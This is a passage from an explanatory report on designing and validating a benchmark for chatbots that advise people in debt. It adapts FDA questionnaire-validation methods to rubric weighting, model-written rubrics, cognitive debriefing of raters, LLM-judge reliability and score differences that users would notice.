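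AI researchers have used both statistics. For *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, a panel of 42 experts rated proposed evaluation criteria. The usual minimum ratio for a panel of that size is 0.29, but the researchers required 0.429, so at least 30 of the 42 experts had to call a criterion necessary.

A debt team that applied these cutoffs mechanically could drop a line that a minority badly needs. Suppose four of the 24 raters have trouble reading, and only those four call the line about unexplained terms essential. The ratio is (4 − 12) / 12, or −0.67, so the team would drop the line. The team should calculate the statistics for each group separately, or at least check who the four are before deleting the line.

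Like Cronbach's alpha, neither statistic detects missing items, and deleting an item can improve the result. If four rubric lines have indices of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, their average is 0.90. Removing the last line raises the average to 0.97, although the rubric then covers one fewer concern. To find omissions, the team has to ask raters an open question before showing them the list, and then compare their answers with the matrix.

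### Who sets the weights

A rubric total is usually a weighted sum. Tkachenko and colleagues give a typical formula, in which v is 1 if the reply meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight. When all weights are positive,

score = Σ(w × v) / Σw.

In their method, a language model labels each criterion critical (weight 5), major (3) or minor (1). Suppose a model labelled five lines of the debt rubric this way, and two chatbots answered the same message.

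| Rubric line | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with one step for today | 5 | fails | meets |
| Explains how to stop calls at work | 3 | meets | meets |
| First step has no unexplained terms | 3 | meets | fails |
| Mentions free debt advice | 1 | meets | fails |
| Is courteous | 1 | meets | fails |
| Weighted score | | 62% | 62% |
| Score with equal weights | | 80% | 40% |

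Reply A scores 40 points higher than reply B under equal weights, but the two tie under the model's scoring weights. The replies are the same in both cases, so the difference in results comes only from the weights. Reply A would not help the people who shut the laptop, whichever weights are used.

FDA recommends justifying the weights, and the debt team could do this by asking people in debt to divide 100 points among the criteria, or to choose between pairs of replies that differ in only one or two respects. The second task is slower but probably more informative, since people can easily say that everything matters when they don't have to give anything up. An average could again hide a minority's view. For example, if one person in ten gives 50 points to plain words and the others give none, the average weight is 5.

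Item counts also act as weights. If 120 of the 200 messages concern credit cards and ten concern rent, a simple average gives credit cards 12 times the weight of rent, regardless of the priorities in the rubric.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) gives a real example of a misleading total. Three Korean language and literature students marked six student essays and 24 essays by language models, using a rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more, but 44.7% of that lead came from two criteria, spelling norms and a suitable register. The student essays scored highest or tied for highest on creativity and natural phrasing, so a reader who cared mainly about creativity would learn little from the total. The study doesn't show that students write more creatively than the models, because it included only six student essays and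 the markers agreed weakly on creativity and natural phrasing.

Some criteria are so important that other points should not make up for failing them. A team can treat such a criterion as a gate and give zero to any reply that fails it. With a gate on the first line, reply A would score 0% and reply B would keep its 62%. But a gate needs strong evidence. If a third of people in debt preferred the full plan, this gate would penalise replies that suited them.

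Model judges may also ignore a gate unless the scoring rule enforces it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often recognised that a reply had broken an essential requirement but still weighed that failure against the reply's other qualities. One task called for a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both replies had failed this requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. The debt team should therefore have the judge mark each line separately and use a program to calculate the score.

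### Items and rubrics written by language models

Writing 200 test cases and a rubric for each takes people a long time, but a language model can draft them in minutes. Mara and Rybak (2026), in *Leveraging large language models in patient-reported outcome measure development*, describe using a model to help word a questionnaire about children's eating. Families found questions about "healthy" food judgemental and consistently preferred "nutritious", which the model suggested. But the model also turned some questions about feeding into questions about parenting in general, which read better but measured something else. Mara and Rybak recommend that people define each concept before a model drafts anything, and that people from the target population test the drafts.

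At the other extreme, *Using Large Language Models for In Silico Development and Simulation* reports a 20-item questionnaire for cataract patients based on patient focus groups that ChatGPT simulated. The simulation continued "until saturation", meaning that ChatGPT had stopped giving new answers to its prompts. This is not evidence of what real patients would say, so it cannot establish content validity.

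The best evidence on model-written rubrics comes from comparing them with rubrics by experts. For the RubricBench study, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of replies with a known human preference. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the replies. Seven models then judged the pairs. They picked the preferred reply 47 to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and 73 to 85% of the time with the experts' rubrics. In a separate comparison, five automatic methods of writing rubrics recovered only 26 to 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched none of the experts'.

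In one task, which resembles a debt question, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the reply to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the calculation, so it favoured a reply that had assumed 3%. A person in debt who relied on such a figure could make a bad decision.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, in many of which the worse reply was longer or better formatted. However, generating more rubrics per task did not close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness on health questions, where models captured the general intent of human-written rubrics but missed their detailed criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, rubrics also vary considerably from one model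 to another, so a team's choice of model partly determines what its benchmark measures.

Automated rubrics sometimes do better than human-written ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an automated method won 70% of its comparisons with other rubrics for research questions, while human-written rubrics won 28% of theirs. Newer methods have also narrowed the gap with experts somewhat. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the same eight replies to each task using rubrics from their method and from experts. The average rank correlation across four benchmarks was 0.43 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship), compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. They still advise having experts review every generated rubric. Current models may do better, since the ones that wrote these rubrics are no longer the strongest.

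Part of the method could work against affected users, though, however good the model is. It compares how often a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion:

edge = (stronger model's pass rate) − (weaker model's pass rate).

If the edge is below −0.10, the method deletes the criterion as misaligned. Suppose the stronger model tends to write thorough eleven-step plans and starts with a single step only 30% of the time, while the weaker model does so 60% of the time. The edge is −0.30, so the method would delete the criterion that people in debt asked for. The method assumes that the stronger model's replies are better, which is what the debt benchmark is meant to test.

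These comparisons show how well models reproduce experts' criteria, but not whether a model that reads interviews with affected users would preserve what those users said. The debt team could test this on its own transcripts, after checking that the model's provider will not retain them or train on them, a risk that Mara and Rybak raise. The team could require the model to attach an exact quotation to every rubric line and use a program to confirm that the quotation appears in a transcript. A person would still have to judge whether the line expresses the same concern as the quotation.

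*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which tries to learn experts' criteria from their comments, uses two measures that suit this check. Recall is the share of the original concerns that the new rubric covers, and precision is the share of the new rubric that comes from those concerns. If the interviews produced 30 concerns and the model's draft rubric covers 24 of them, recall is 80%. If 30 of the draft's 40 lines trace back to a concern, precision is 75%. The team should then check whether the people who raised the six missing concerns have something in common, such as trouble reading.

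## Testing whether items and rubrics are understood as intended

Graders can misread a rubric line even when it traces back to an exact quotation. The debt team wrote "The reply starts with one step that the writer can take today" for the participant who felt sick and shut the laptop. One grader might take "today" to mean "soon", and another might fail a reply because it opens with a sentence of sympathy. Questionnaire developers look for such misreadings through cognitive debriefing, in which people from the target population work through a draft and explain what they think it means.

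### How a debriefing works

Patrick and colleagues recommend recruiting typical members of the population along with people who are likely to have trouble, such as those with poor sight or little education. The interviewer asks each participant to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while reading and answering. Most people find this unnatural, so the interviewer has them practise first.

The interviewer then uses probes to check what the participant understood. Asking the participant to explain the question in their own words is better than asking "Is this question clear?", because someone who has misunderstood a question can sincerely say it is clear. For the response options, the interviewer can ask why the participant chose one and when they would choose another. The interviewer also asks about experiences that the questionnaire leaves out, since this is the last chance to find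 missing content before a large trial.

After a round of interviews, the developers revise the draft and test it on new participants. In the task force's example, one question asked how severe the patient's pain had been since waking. Some patients didn't know whether to average the day's pain or pick the worst, so the developers added "at its worst". They didn't change a question about worry after the first round, but in the second round some patients couldn't tell whether it meant now, today or all week. The developers record each change in the item-tracking matrix.

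If four out of five participants misunderstand a question, the developers clearly have to rewrite it, but the decision is harder if only one or two do. Patrick and colleagues cite a suggestion that seven to ten interviews are enough to confirm understanding, but they set no fixed number. If one person in ten would misread a question, the chance of interviewing no one who misreads it is 48% with seven interviews and 35% with ten.

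### Four stages at which an answer can fail

Many debriefing studies sort problems using a model that Roger Tourangeau published in 1984. To answer a question about coughing, a patient has to understand what counts as a cough (comprehension), remember when they coughed (recall), decide how bad it was (judgement) and pick an option (response). A question can fail at any stage. For example, *What do you think it means?* discusses a question about how many days the respondent has "recently" spent in training on evidence-based practice. Someone who doesn't know what counts as recent, or as evidence-based practice, already has trouble at the comprehension stage.

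Murphy, Hollinghurst and Salisbury (2018), in *Qualitative assessment of the primary care outcomes questionnaire*, tested a 28-item draft on 20 patients in Bristol, in rounds of seven, seven and six. When asked how much of her doctor's or nurse's advice on healthy living she followed, one woman ticked "most of the advice", although she had said earlier in the interview that she often ignored it. The researchers placed the problem at the judgement stage of answering, because she seemed to be choosing the respectable answer. They added an opening sentence to the question saying that people don't always follow medical advice, for a variety of reasons.

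Another patient reported being bothered "quite a bit" by physical symptoms, although her last bad asthma attack had been five years earlier. The phrase "at the moment" had confused her, so the researchers added "currently".

The researchers found 41 problems in the first round, 23 in the second and 7 in the third, or about 5.9, 3.3 and 1.2 per patient. Four of the first seven patients were aged 75 or over, and none of the later ones were. Even the three younger patients in the first round averaged 5.3 problems, so the rewording probably helped, but nobody aged 75 or over checked the final wording.

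Murphy and colleagues also tested a version that asked how things had changed since the last appointment. Three of the six patients who tried it answered at least partly according to how they felt now, and the researchers abandoned that version. Anyone who uses a question about change as an anchor should therefore also ask respondents how they understood it.

Probing can suggest that people misunderstood a question when they did not. One patient gave a wrong definition of "symptoms" when asked, though she had apparently understood the word well enough to answer the original question correctly. A developer who treated every such answer as evidence of a faulty question would rewrite questions that work.

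Experts can't replace patients when testing whether items are understood as intended. In *Forward-backward translation and content validity study of the German version*, Wildenauer, Schöbel and colleagues (2026) tested a sleep apnoea questionnaire on 20 patients in two rounds and surveyed 14 sleep experts. The experts found it easy to understand overall, but the patients often took "sleepiness" to mean "tiredness" and vice versa, and many struggled to tell "not applicable" from "not at all". In the questions about unsafe situations, the researchers replaced "not applicable" with a statement that the patient doesn't drive or operate machinery.

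### Whether a message to a chatbot needs this test

The debt team needs to know what a test message means to the people who would send it, even though only a chatbot has to answer it. The team should still leave messages like "card people keep ringing my job can they do that" as they are, because real users write unclear messages and tidying them up would make the benchmark less realistic.

Suppose a test message reads "got a letter about my rent what do i do", and the rubric requires advice about arrears. The chatbots' scores can't show whether people in debt would read the message that way, so the team asks ten of them. If all ten assume that the letter is about arrears, a chatbot that explains rent increases has misread the message. If four think of a rent increase, the rubric penalises a reasonable reading, and the team should give credit to a reply that asks which it is.

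People also have to understand the rubric. People in debt can say whether a test case resembles their own situation and whether the rubric describes an answer they could use. Human raters can explain what they take "harmful" or "helpful" to mean. A model judge can also produce an explanation, but the team needs other evidence of how it applies the rubric.

Tourangeau's stages apply to a rater with little change.

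| Stage | What the rater does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Works out what "one step that the writer can take today" means | Takes "today" to mean "soon" |
| Recall | Finds the step in the reply and keeps the writer's circumstances in mind | Forgets that the writer has no money until payday |
| Judgement | Decides whether the writer could take the step | Gives a proxy report based on what the rater would manage |
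| Response | Marks the line as met or not met | Wants to say "partly" and has to guess |

### Debriefing one debt item

In one of the debt team's test cases, the writer owes rent, council tax and two card debts, and asks "where do i even start". The team shows this case and two replies to eight people in debt and four raters. Reply A begins "Ring your landlord today and offer what you can." Reply B begins "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening. Text or email your landlord tonight to say you're getting advice about the rent."

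| Asked of | Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| People in debt | "What is going on for the person who wrote this?" | "They've stopped opening the post." |
| People in debt | "How would you have put it?" | "I wouldn't list it all. I'd say I'm behind on everything." |
| People in debt | "What would you do after reading each reply?" | "I'd put off the call. I could send a text." |
| People in debt | "What would a good reply have that this rubric line leaves out?" | "Some way of doing it without talking to anyone." |
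| Raters | "What does this line mean, in your own words?" | "The very first sentence has to be the step." |
| Raters | "What would have to change in the reply for you to mark it differently?" | "If B dropped the sympathy, I'd pass it." |

The team then revises the item and records the reasons.

| Part | Original | Revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A list of four debts, then "where do i even start" | "im behind on everything where do i even start", with the list moved to the grader's notes | Six of eight people in debt said they wouldn't list their debts. |
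| Rubric | The reply starts with one step that the writer can take today. | The first action that the reply suggests is one the writer can finish today without paying anything. Sympathy or explanation may come before it. | Two of four raters failed reply B for its opening sentence. |
| Rubric | None | If that action means contacting someone, the reply offers a way to do it in writing. | Five of eight people in debt said they would put off a phone call. |

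The new message is more realistic, but it leaves out what the writer owes. In the second round, raters might disagree about a reply that begins by asking which bills are overdue. Evidence from medicine suggests that such missing information matters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether replies in OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall.

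In a subset with extra labels, they disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the conversations were better specified. The debt team should still add a rule for its own gap, for example that a question counts as the first action if the writer can answer it from memory.

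The team can't debrief all 200 test cases this way. Wildenauer and colleagues' interviews averaged an hour for a 40-item questionnaire that had no rubrics. The team could instead debrief every rubric line that recurs across items, a random sample of messages, and any item on which raters disagree.

### Disagreement about words and disagreement about values

Raters applying a rubric can disagree for several reasons, which a majority vote does not distinguish. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) identifies three: mistakes about the task, which call for better training; ambiguous rules, which call for clearer wording; and different values, which call for discussion of whose view should count.

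One study used 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each labelled safe or unsafe by 123 people. For each person, the researchers fitted a simple set of rules that predicted that person's labels, then compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others had marked replies unsafe for changing the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover.

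Labels alone can't show why a rater chose them. Someone who marks a friendly reply to a hateful user as unsafe may have misunderstood the task, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't be friendly to such a user. The debt team can ask its raters to explain their marks, but Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. The team can then check the explanations by testing whether rewording the rubric or editing the reply changes the marks.

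| What the team finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A rater marked down a reply because the user was rude. | Mistake about the task | Retrain the rater. |
| Raters give different meanings for "today". | Wording | Rewrite the line and test it again. |
| One rater didn't know that the writer had no phone credit. | Missing information | Add it to the grader's notes. |
| Raters agree on what the line means and what the reply says, but one thinks an easy first step is wrong when eviction is close. | Values | Ask people in debt, and report the split if it remains. |

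In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight five-point scales. They had first attended a 90-minute session to align their use of the rubric. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

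The experts agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C explained that a high score required the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a disagreement about values that better measurement can't resolve.

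That conclusion seems only partly right, because the two psychiatrists were applying different rules under one heading. The researchers could have split the criterion into "The reply says that it comes from an AI, not a professional" and "The reply suggests professional help". Experts A and C would probably have agreed on whether a reply met each criterion. They might still have disagreed about how many points each deserved, which would be a disagreement about values. The study didn't test this, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained.

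*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar problem in marking essays for the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and three model judges all identified the same missing citation, but one examiner put such answers in a low band, the other two in a high band, and the models in the middle. The exam regulations didn't specify which band applied. Rewording them would make the marks agree, but someone would first have to decide how serious the omission is.

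*PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of people's judgements about AI harm, draws on research that treats disagreement as information to preserve. This makes sense when people hold different values, but if raters disagree only because of bad wording, preserving their disagreement leaves the wording uncorrected.

### How model judges read a rubric

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model judge has to apply one interpretation of a word such as "harmful" to give a score. The team gets a definite score, with no sign that other interpretations were possible.

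How closely a model's interpretation of a rubric matches people's depends on the rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five model judges with three people on the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people for task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high for two more subjective rubrics.

Model judges also tend to agree with one another when they disagree with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared automated judges with human ratings on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from benchmarks. In all seven sets where most criteria had graded levels, the automated judges agreed more with each other than with the human ratings. For essays by language learners, 36.3% of human ratings were in the top two levels, while three language models and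 Jev, a classifier-like judge that gives no reasons, put at most 4.2% of their ratings there.

The judges may have scored the essays too low because the human raters followed conventions that the judges' criteria didn't mention, or because the judges read the criteria too literally. The human raters also worked from the benchmarks' original instructions, while the judges got the researchers' versions, and the study can't separate these explanations. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving untrained people the same texts as the judges. If those people also scored the essays too low, the wording would be the more likely cause.

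Letting models find and fix the unclear wording themselves would be much cheaper, but it did not detectably improve their agreement with human experts when Han and Kim (2026) tested it in *Agreement Without Alignment*. The test used five model judges and 129,770 requests. Han and Kim identified the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the judges, rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 from 0.577, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with human experts barely changed (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations, the rewriting produced no detectable gain in either kind of agreement.

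The model that rewrote the clauses had no human ratings and wasn't told what raters or users thought the clauses meant, so the judges could agree on a reading that wasn't the intended one. Han and Kim didn't test revisions based on interviews, so their result doesn't show that those would fail too. Their way of finding contested clauses could still help the debt team decide what to debrief. But the team should also debrief some uncontested lines, because models can agree on a wrong answer. When Jev was confidently wrong in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

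A model judge can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the score, so asking for one doesn't solve the problem. In Han and Kim's medical test, the official grading prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, yet its verdicts matched the physicians' least well of the six versions tested. Asking for an explanation didn't guarantee better verdicts, though it may not have caused the worse match, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

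The debt team can learn more by editing a reply and checking how the marks change. Reply B meets both revised rubric lines, so the team knows how each edit should affect its marks.

| Edit to reply B | "Can finish today without paying" | "Offers a way to do it in writing" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sympathy | Still met | Still met |
| Change "Text or email" to "Ring" | Still met | Not met |
| Start with "List everything you've spent in the past three months" | Not met | Does not apply |
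| Add headings and bold type | Still met | Still met |

The team should repeat each edit on several replies and run the judge more than once, because its verdicts can vary. If the judge still passes the "Ring" version on the second line, it is misapplying that line, even if its explanation includes the point that phone calls are hard for people in debt. The team can then reword the line for the judge and repeat the test, or have a person mark it instead.

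## Finding the score difference that people would notice

Suppose the debt team's judge now applies the rubric as intended, and chatbot B scores 75% on the benchmark while chatbot A scores 71%. Before the charity chooses B, it needs to know whether people in debt would notice the four-point gap, and whether they would care. Outcome researchers face the same question when patients on a new drug average two points better on a 15-point scale. FDA addresses it in the fourth of its patient-focused guidance documents, issued as a draft in April 2023 and still a draft three years later (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026, *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*).

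### Meaningful differences and meaningful regions

Anyone can understand the change if a diary shows that a patient got up twice a night to urinate instead of five times. But a total of 14 out of 20 on a measure of functioning means nothing to most people. FDA describes two ways of relating such scores to patients' experience.

A meaningful score difference is a gap between two scores that patients would consider large enough to matter. Patients disagree about how large that is, so FDA asks for a range that reflects most patients' views. In FDA's example, earlier studies gave a range of 3 to 5 points on a 20-point measure. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect lies above 5, most patients would probably consider the average effect meaningful. If the interval overlaps the range or falls below it, the evidence for a meaningful effect is much weaker.

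The second method divides the scale into meaningful score regions, each corresponding to a distinct experience. Researchers might ask patients whether their impairment is absent, mild, moderate or severe, then look at the scores of patients who gave each answer. In FDA's illustration, this produces four regions, each about five points wide. An average effect of more than five points would then move a patient into a different region, whatever their starting score. The company also has to show that patients consider a move of one region meaningful.

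A single question from the questionnaire can also describe the score regions. FDA gives the example of a hypothetical mobility scale from 0 to 100, on which a score of 40 corresponds to "much difficulty" walking up a flight of stairs and a score of 60 to "little difficulty". The debt team could do the same with one rubric line. It could report, for example, that chatbots scoring about 60% start with a step the user can take today in half their replies, and that those scoring about 80% do so in nine out of ten. The charity would learn more from this than from the two percentages alone.

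With either method, FDA wants the company to set its range or regions before the trial. A company that chose them afterwards could pick whichever made its drug look best, and an AI developer could do the same with a benchmark.

### Relating scores to an anchor

To find a meaningful difference, researchers usually need an anchor, an external rating that people can interpret directly. One common anchor is a global impression of change, in which patients say how much better or worse they are than at the start. Another is a global impression of severity, in which patients say how bad the symptom is now, and researchers compare answers from two dates.

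FDA recommends using several anchors and giving more weight to the better ones. A good anchor covers the same concept as the score, or a broader one that includes it, and refers to the same period. Researchers should check in cognitive interviews that patients understand the anchor. They also need evidence about which step on it matters to patients, because they cannot tell from the words alone whether patients regard the step from "severe" to "moderate" as a great relief or as barely worth mentioning.

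The next step is to compare the score changes with people's answers. FDA suggests tabulating the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the score change for patients whose severity rating improved by one category, with a separate row for each starting category. The median is an obvious candidate for the threshold, but the other columns show how many patients it would misclassify, since some will notice a smaller change and others will regard a larger one as unimportant.

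If patients who report no change have similar score changes to patients who report a small improvement, the threshold is uncertain and the range should be wide. The range should also widen when different anchors, studies or groups of patients produce different thresholds. A wide range makes it harder to show that a drug's effect is meaningful, so companies have a reason to look for good anchors.

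### Why the spread of scores is not enough

Researchers can calculate a threshold much more cheaply from the scores alone, using what are called distribution-based methods. Take a questionnaire on which patients' scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 12 points and a reliability, r, of 0.84. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. Three common formulas then give three different answers:

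half a standard deviation = 0.5 × SD = 6 points

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r) = 12 × √0.16 = 4.8 points

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 4.8 ≈ 13.3 points.

The first is a rule of thumb, and the second is the typical size of the error in one score. The third is the change in one patient's score that measurement error alone would exceed only 5% of the time. It includes √2 because a change involves two scores, each with its own error.

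None of these numbers depends on what patients think. Half a standard deviation depends on who is in the sample. If the researchers excluded the healthiest and sickest patients and the standard deviation fell to 8, the threshold would drop from 6 points to 4, although nobody's view of their own health had changed. The standard error of measurement also depends on how reliable the questionnaire is. If a better questionnaire raised reliability to 0.99, the error would fall to 1.2 points and the smallest detectable change to 3.3. The researchers could then detect smaller changes, but those changes would matter no more to patients than before.

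For this reason FDA does not accept distribution-based methods as the only basis for a threshold, though it considers them useful for describing how much scores vary through error. In the example, a six-point change in one patient's score would count as meaningful under the half-SD rule, even though it could easily be due to error.

Benchmark teams need the same check. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, carried it out for benchmarks on which a model judge scores the replies, using 350,000 judgements. The formula has the same form:

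minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

The error variance reflects the choice of test messages, the choice of judge and the judge's inconsistency from one run to the next. For four sets of test messages, the minimum detectable difference between two systems ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers, and their median was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversations, were smaller than that benchmark's minimum detectable difference.

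Adding more test messages helps only up to a point, because a judge that favours one chatbot's style may do so on every message. With a single judge and unlimited messages, the minimum would still have been 0.40 to 1.09 points. These figures may be somewhat high for current judges, since Anand's panel of nine included one deliberately weak judge and one that represented older published work.

### A study with people in debt

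Medical thresholds usually come from patients whose condition changes over time. A benchmark compares two systems or two versions of one system, and there may be no person who changes. The FDA also allows thresholds based on how patients perceive the difference between two written descriptions of a patient's condition, which is much closer to what a benchmark team needs. The debt team can show the same people both chatbots' replies and ask them about the difference.

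Suppose the team recruits 300 people from the benchmark's stated population. Each participant picks the five test messages closest to their own situation and reads both chatbots' replies to all five. Five messages are better than one because the rubric has five points per message, so two replies to a single message either tie or differ by at least 20 percentage points. Over five messages, the chatbots' scores can differ by as little as 4 percentage points.

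The team hides the chatbots' names and randomises which set comes first, because order can affect the results. When Anand had model judges choose between two replies, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second. People may have a similar bias, or may find the second set easier because the first has already explained the problem.

After reading each set of replies, participants answer the first anchor question, "Could you take the next step?", by choosing "no", "with a lot of difficulty", "with a little difficulty" or "easily". After reading both sets, they answer the second: "Which replies would make it easier for you to do something about the problem?" A grader who hasn't seen their answers scores the same replies with the rubric. The table shows invented results for the second question. A positive gap means B scored higher.

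| Participant's answer | People | Score gap, 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B much easier | 48 | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| B a little easier | 81 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| No difference | 96 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| A a little easier | 48 | −16 | −8 | −4 |
| A much easier | 27 | −32 | −20 | −12 |

People who found one set of replies a little easier had typically read sets whose scores differed by 8 to 12 points. The first question gives a higher figure. Suppose that, among participants who rated one chatbot exactly one level above the other, the median gap in favour of that chatbot was 16 points. The team would then report a range of 8 to 16 points.

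The range has to be fairly wide because the answers overlap. At least a quarter of the people who saw no difference had read replies that scored 8 or more points higher for B. The team should also interview some participants about what they meant by "a little easier". If most say they would have done the same thing after reading either set, a small difference doesn't matter to them, and the team should use the "much easier" answers instead. On the second question, that would raise the threshold to between 20 and 24 points.

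The charity can use the range of 8 to 16 points to interpret the gaps on the full 200 messages. The intervals below are also invented.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% confidence interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 4 | −1 to 9 | B may be no better, or just better enough for some people to notice. |
| Updated B over old B | 4 | 2 to 6 | The update is better, but by less than most people would notice. |
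| C over B | 21 | 17 to 25 | Most people would probably notice. |

The first two gaps are the same size, but the second interval is narrower because two versions of one chatbot often give similar replies. The charity could reasonably choose between A and B on price, privacy or the debt advisers' accuracy scores. If it wants to detect every difference that people would notice, the team would have to add messages or judges until the benchmark can reliably detect gaps of 8 points, and then compare B with A again.

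### When a significant gap is too small to notice

Researchers often call a gap between two systems significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. This depends heavily on the number of test items. Suppose one system answers 72% of 10,000 questions correctly and another answers 70% of a separate 10,000. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 10,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0064,

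or 0.64 percentage points. The two-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A user would have trouble noticing a difference of about two percentage points. Someone who asked each system 50 questions would get, on average, one more correct answer from the better one. If each answer is independently right or wrong, someone who asked each system ten questions would see the better system do better 44% of the time, the worse system do better 36% of the time, and a tie about 19% of the time. The user would also need to be able to tell which answers are correct.

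With enough test items, almost any real gap between two systems' scores becomes statistically significant. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) showed this for machine translation in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* by drawing larger and larger test sets from the same material. The gap between two systems stayed roughly constant, while the p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the systems were equally good) kept falling. They still recommend significance tests, especially for small gaps, because a gap that might be due to chance is no basis for choosing a system.

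Elo ratings raise the same question in another form. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena ask people to choose between two chatbots' replies and turn the votes into ratings. On the usual 400-point scale, a chatbot that leads by D points should win this share of comparisons:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a 20-point lead, 10^(−0.05) is about 0.891, so P is 1/1.891, or 52.9%. The leader wins about 53 of every 100 comparisons. It would win 64 with a 100-point lead and 76 with a 200-point lead.

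Even these percentages don't show how noticeable the difference is. People might tell the replies apart in only 6 comparisons out of 100, always choose the higher-scoring chatbot in those, and guess in the rest. Or 53% of people might strongly prefer that chatbot and 47% the other. Both cases would produce a lead of about 20 points, but in the second, everyone notices the difference and the charity's choice matters to everyone.

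Voters can show which case applies if they are allowed to declare a tie. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), 15 participants compared replies from a large model with replies that a very small model had started and the large one had finished. In 150 judgements, they preferred the combination 28.0% of the time and the large model alone 22.7% of the time, and rated the two as equivalent 49.3% of the time. If each tie counts as half a win, the combination won 52.7%, a lead of about 18 Elo points. That lead alone would not show that participants saw no difference in quality about half the time. With so few judgements, it could also easily be due to chance.

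### Studies that link score gaps to human judgement

AI researchers have come closest to an anchor study in machine translation. For years, the standard score in that field was BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Researchers commonly treated a gain of one or two BLEU points as reliable. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that human raters judged the two systems to be of similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs that were 3 to 5 points apart.

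Kocmi and colleagues asked how large the score gap between two systems has to be before people notice it. They used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of systems, covering 94 languages. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps, counted how often the automatic score and the human raters agreed on which system was better, and then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table gives the gap needed for three levels of agreement, for BLEU and for a newer score that uses a trained model.

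| Agreement with human ranking | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

A two-point BLEU gain agreed with the human ranking about 77% of the time overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement was about 90% when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when the systems were unrelated. A debt team that derived its threshold from two versions of one chatbot therefore couldn't assume that the threshold applied to chatbots from different companies.

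The study has three limits as a model for the debt benchmark. Its raters were paid annotators, who may care about different things from someone who needs a landlord's letter translated. Kocmi and colleagues counted how often people and scores agreed on the ranking, so a barely visible difference counted as much as an obvious one. Almost none of the systems were based on large language models.

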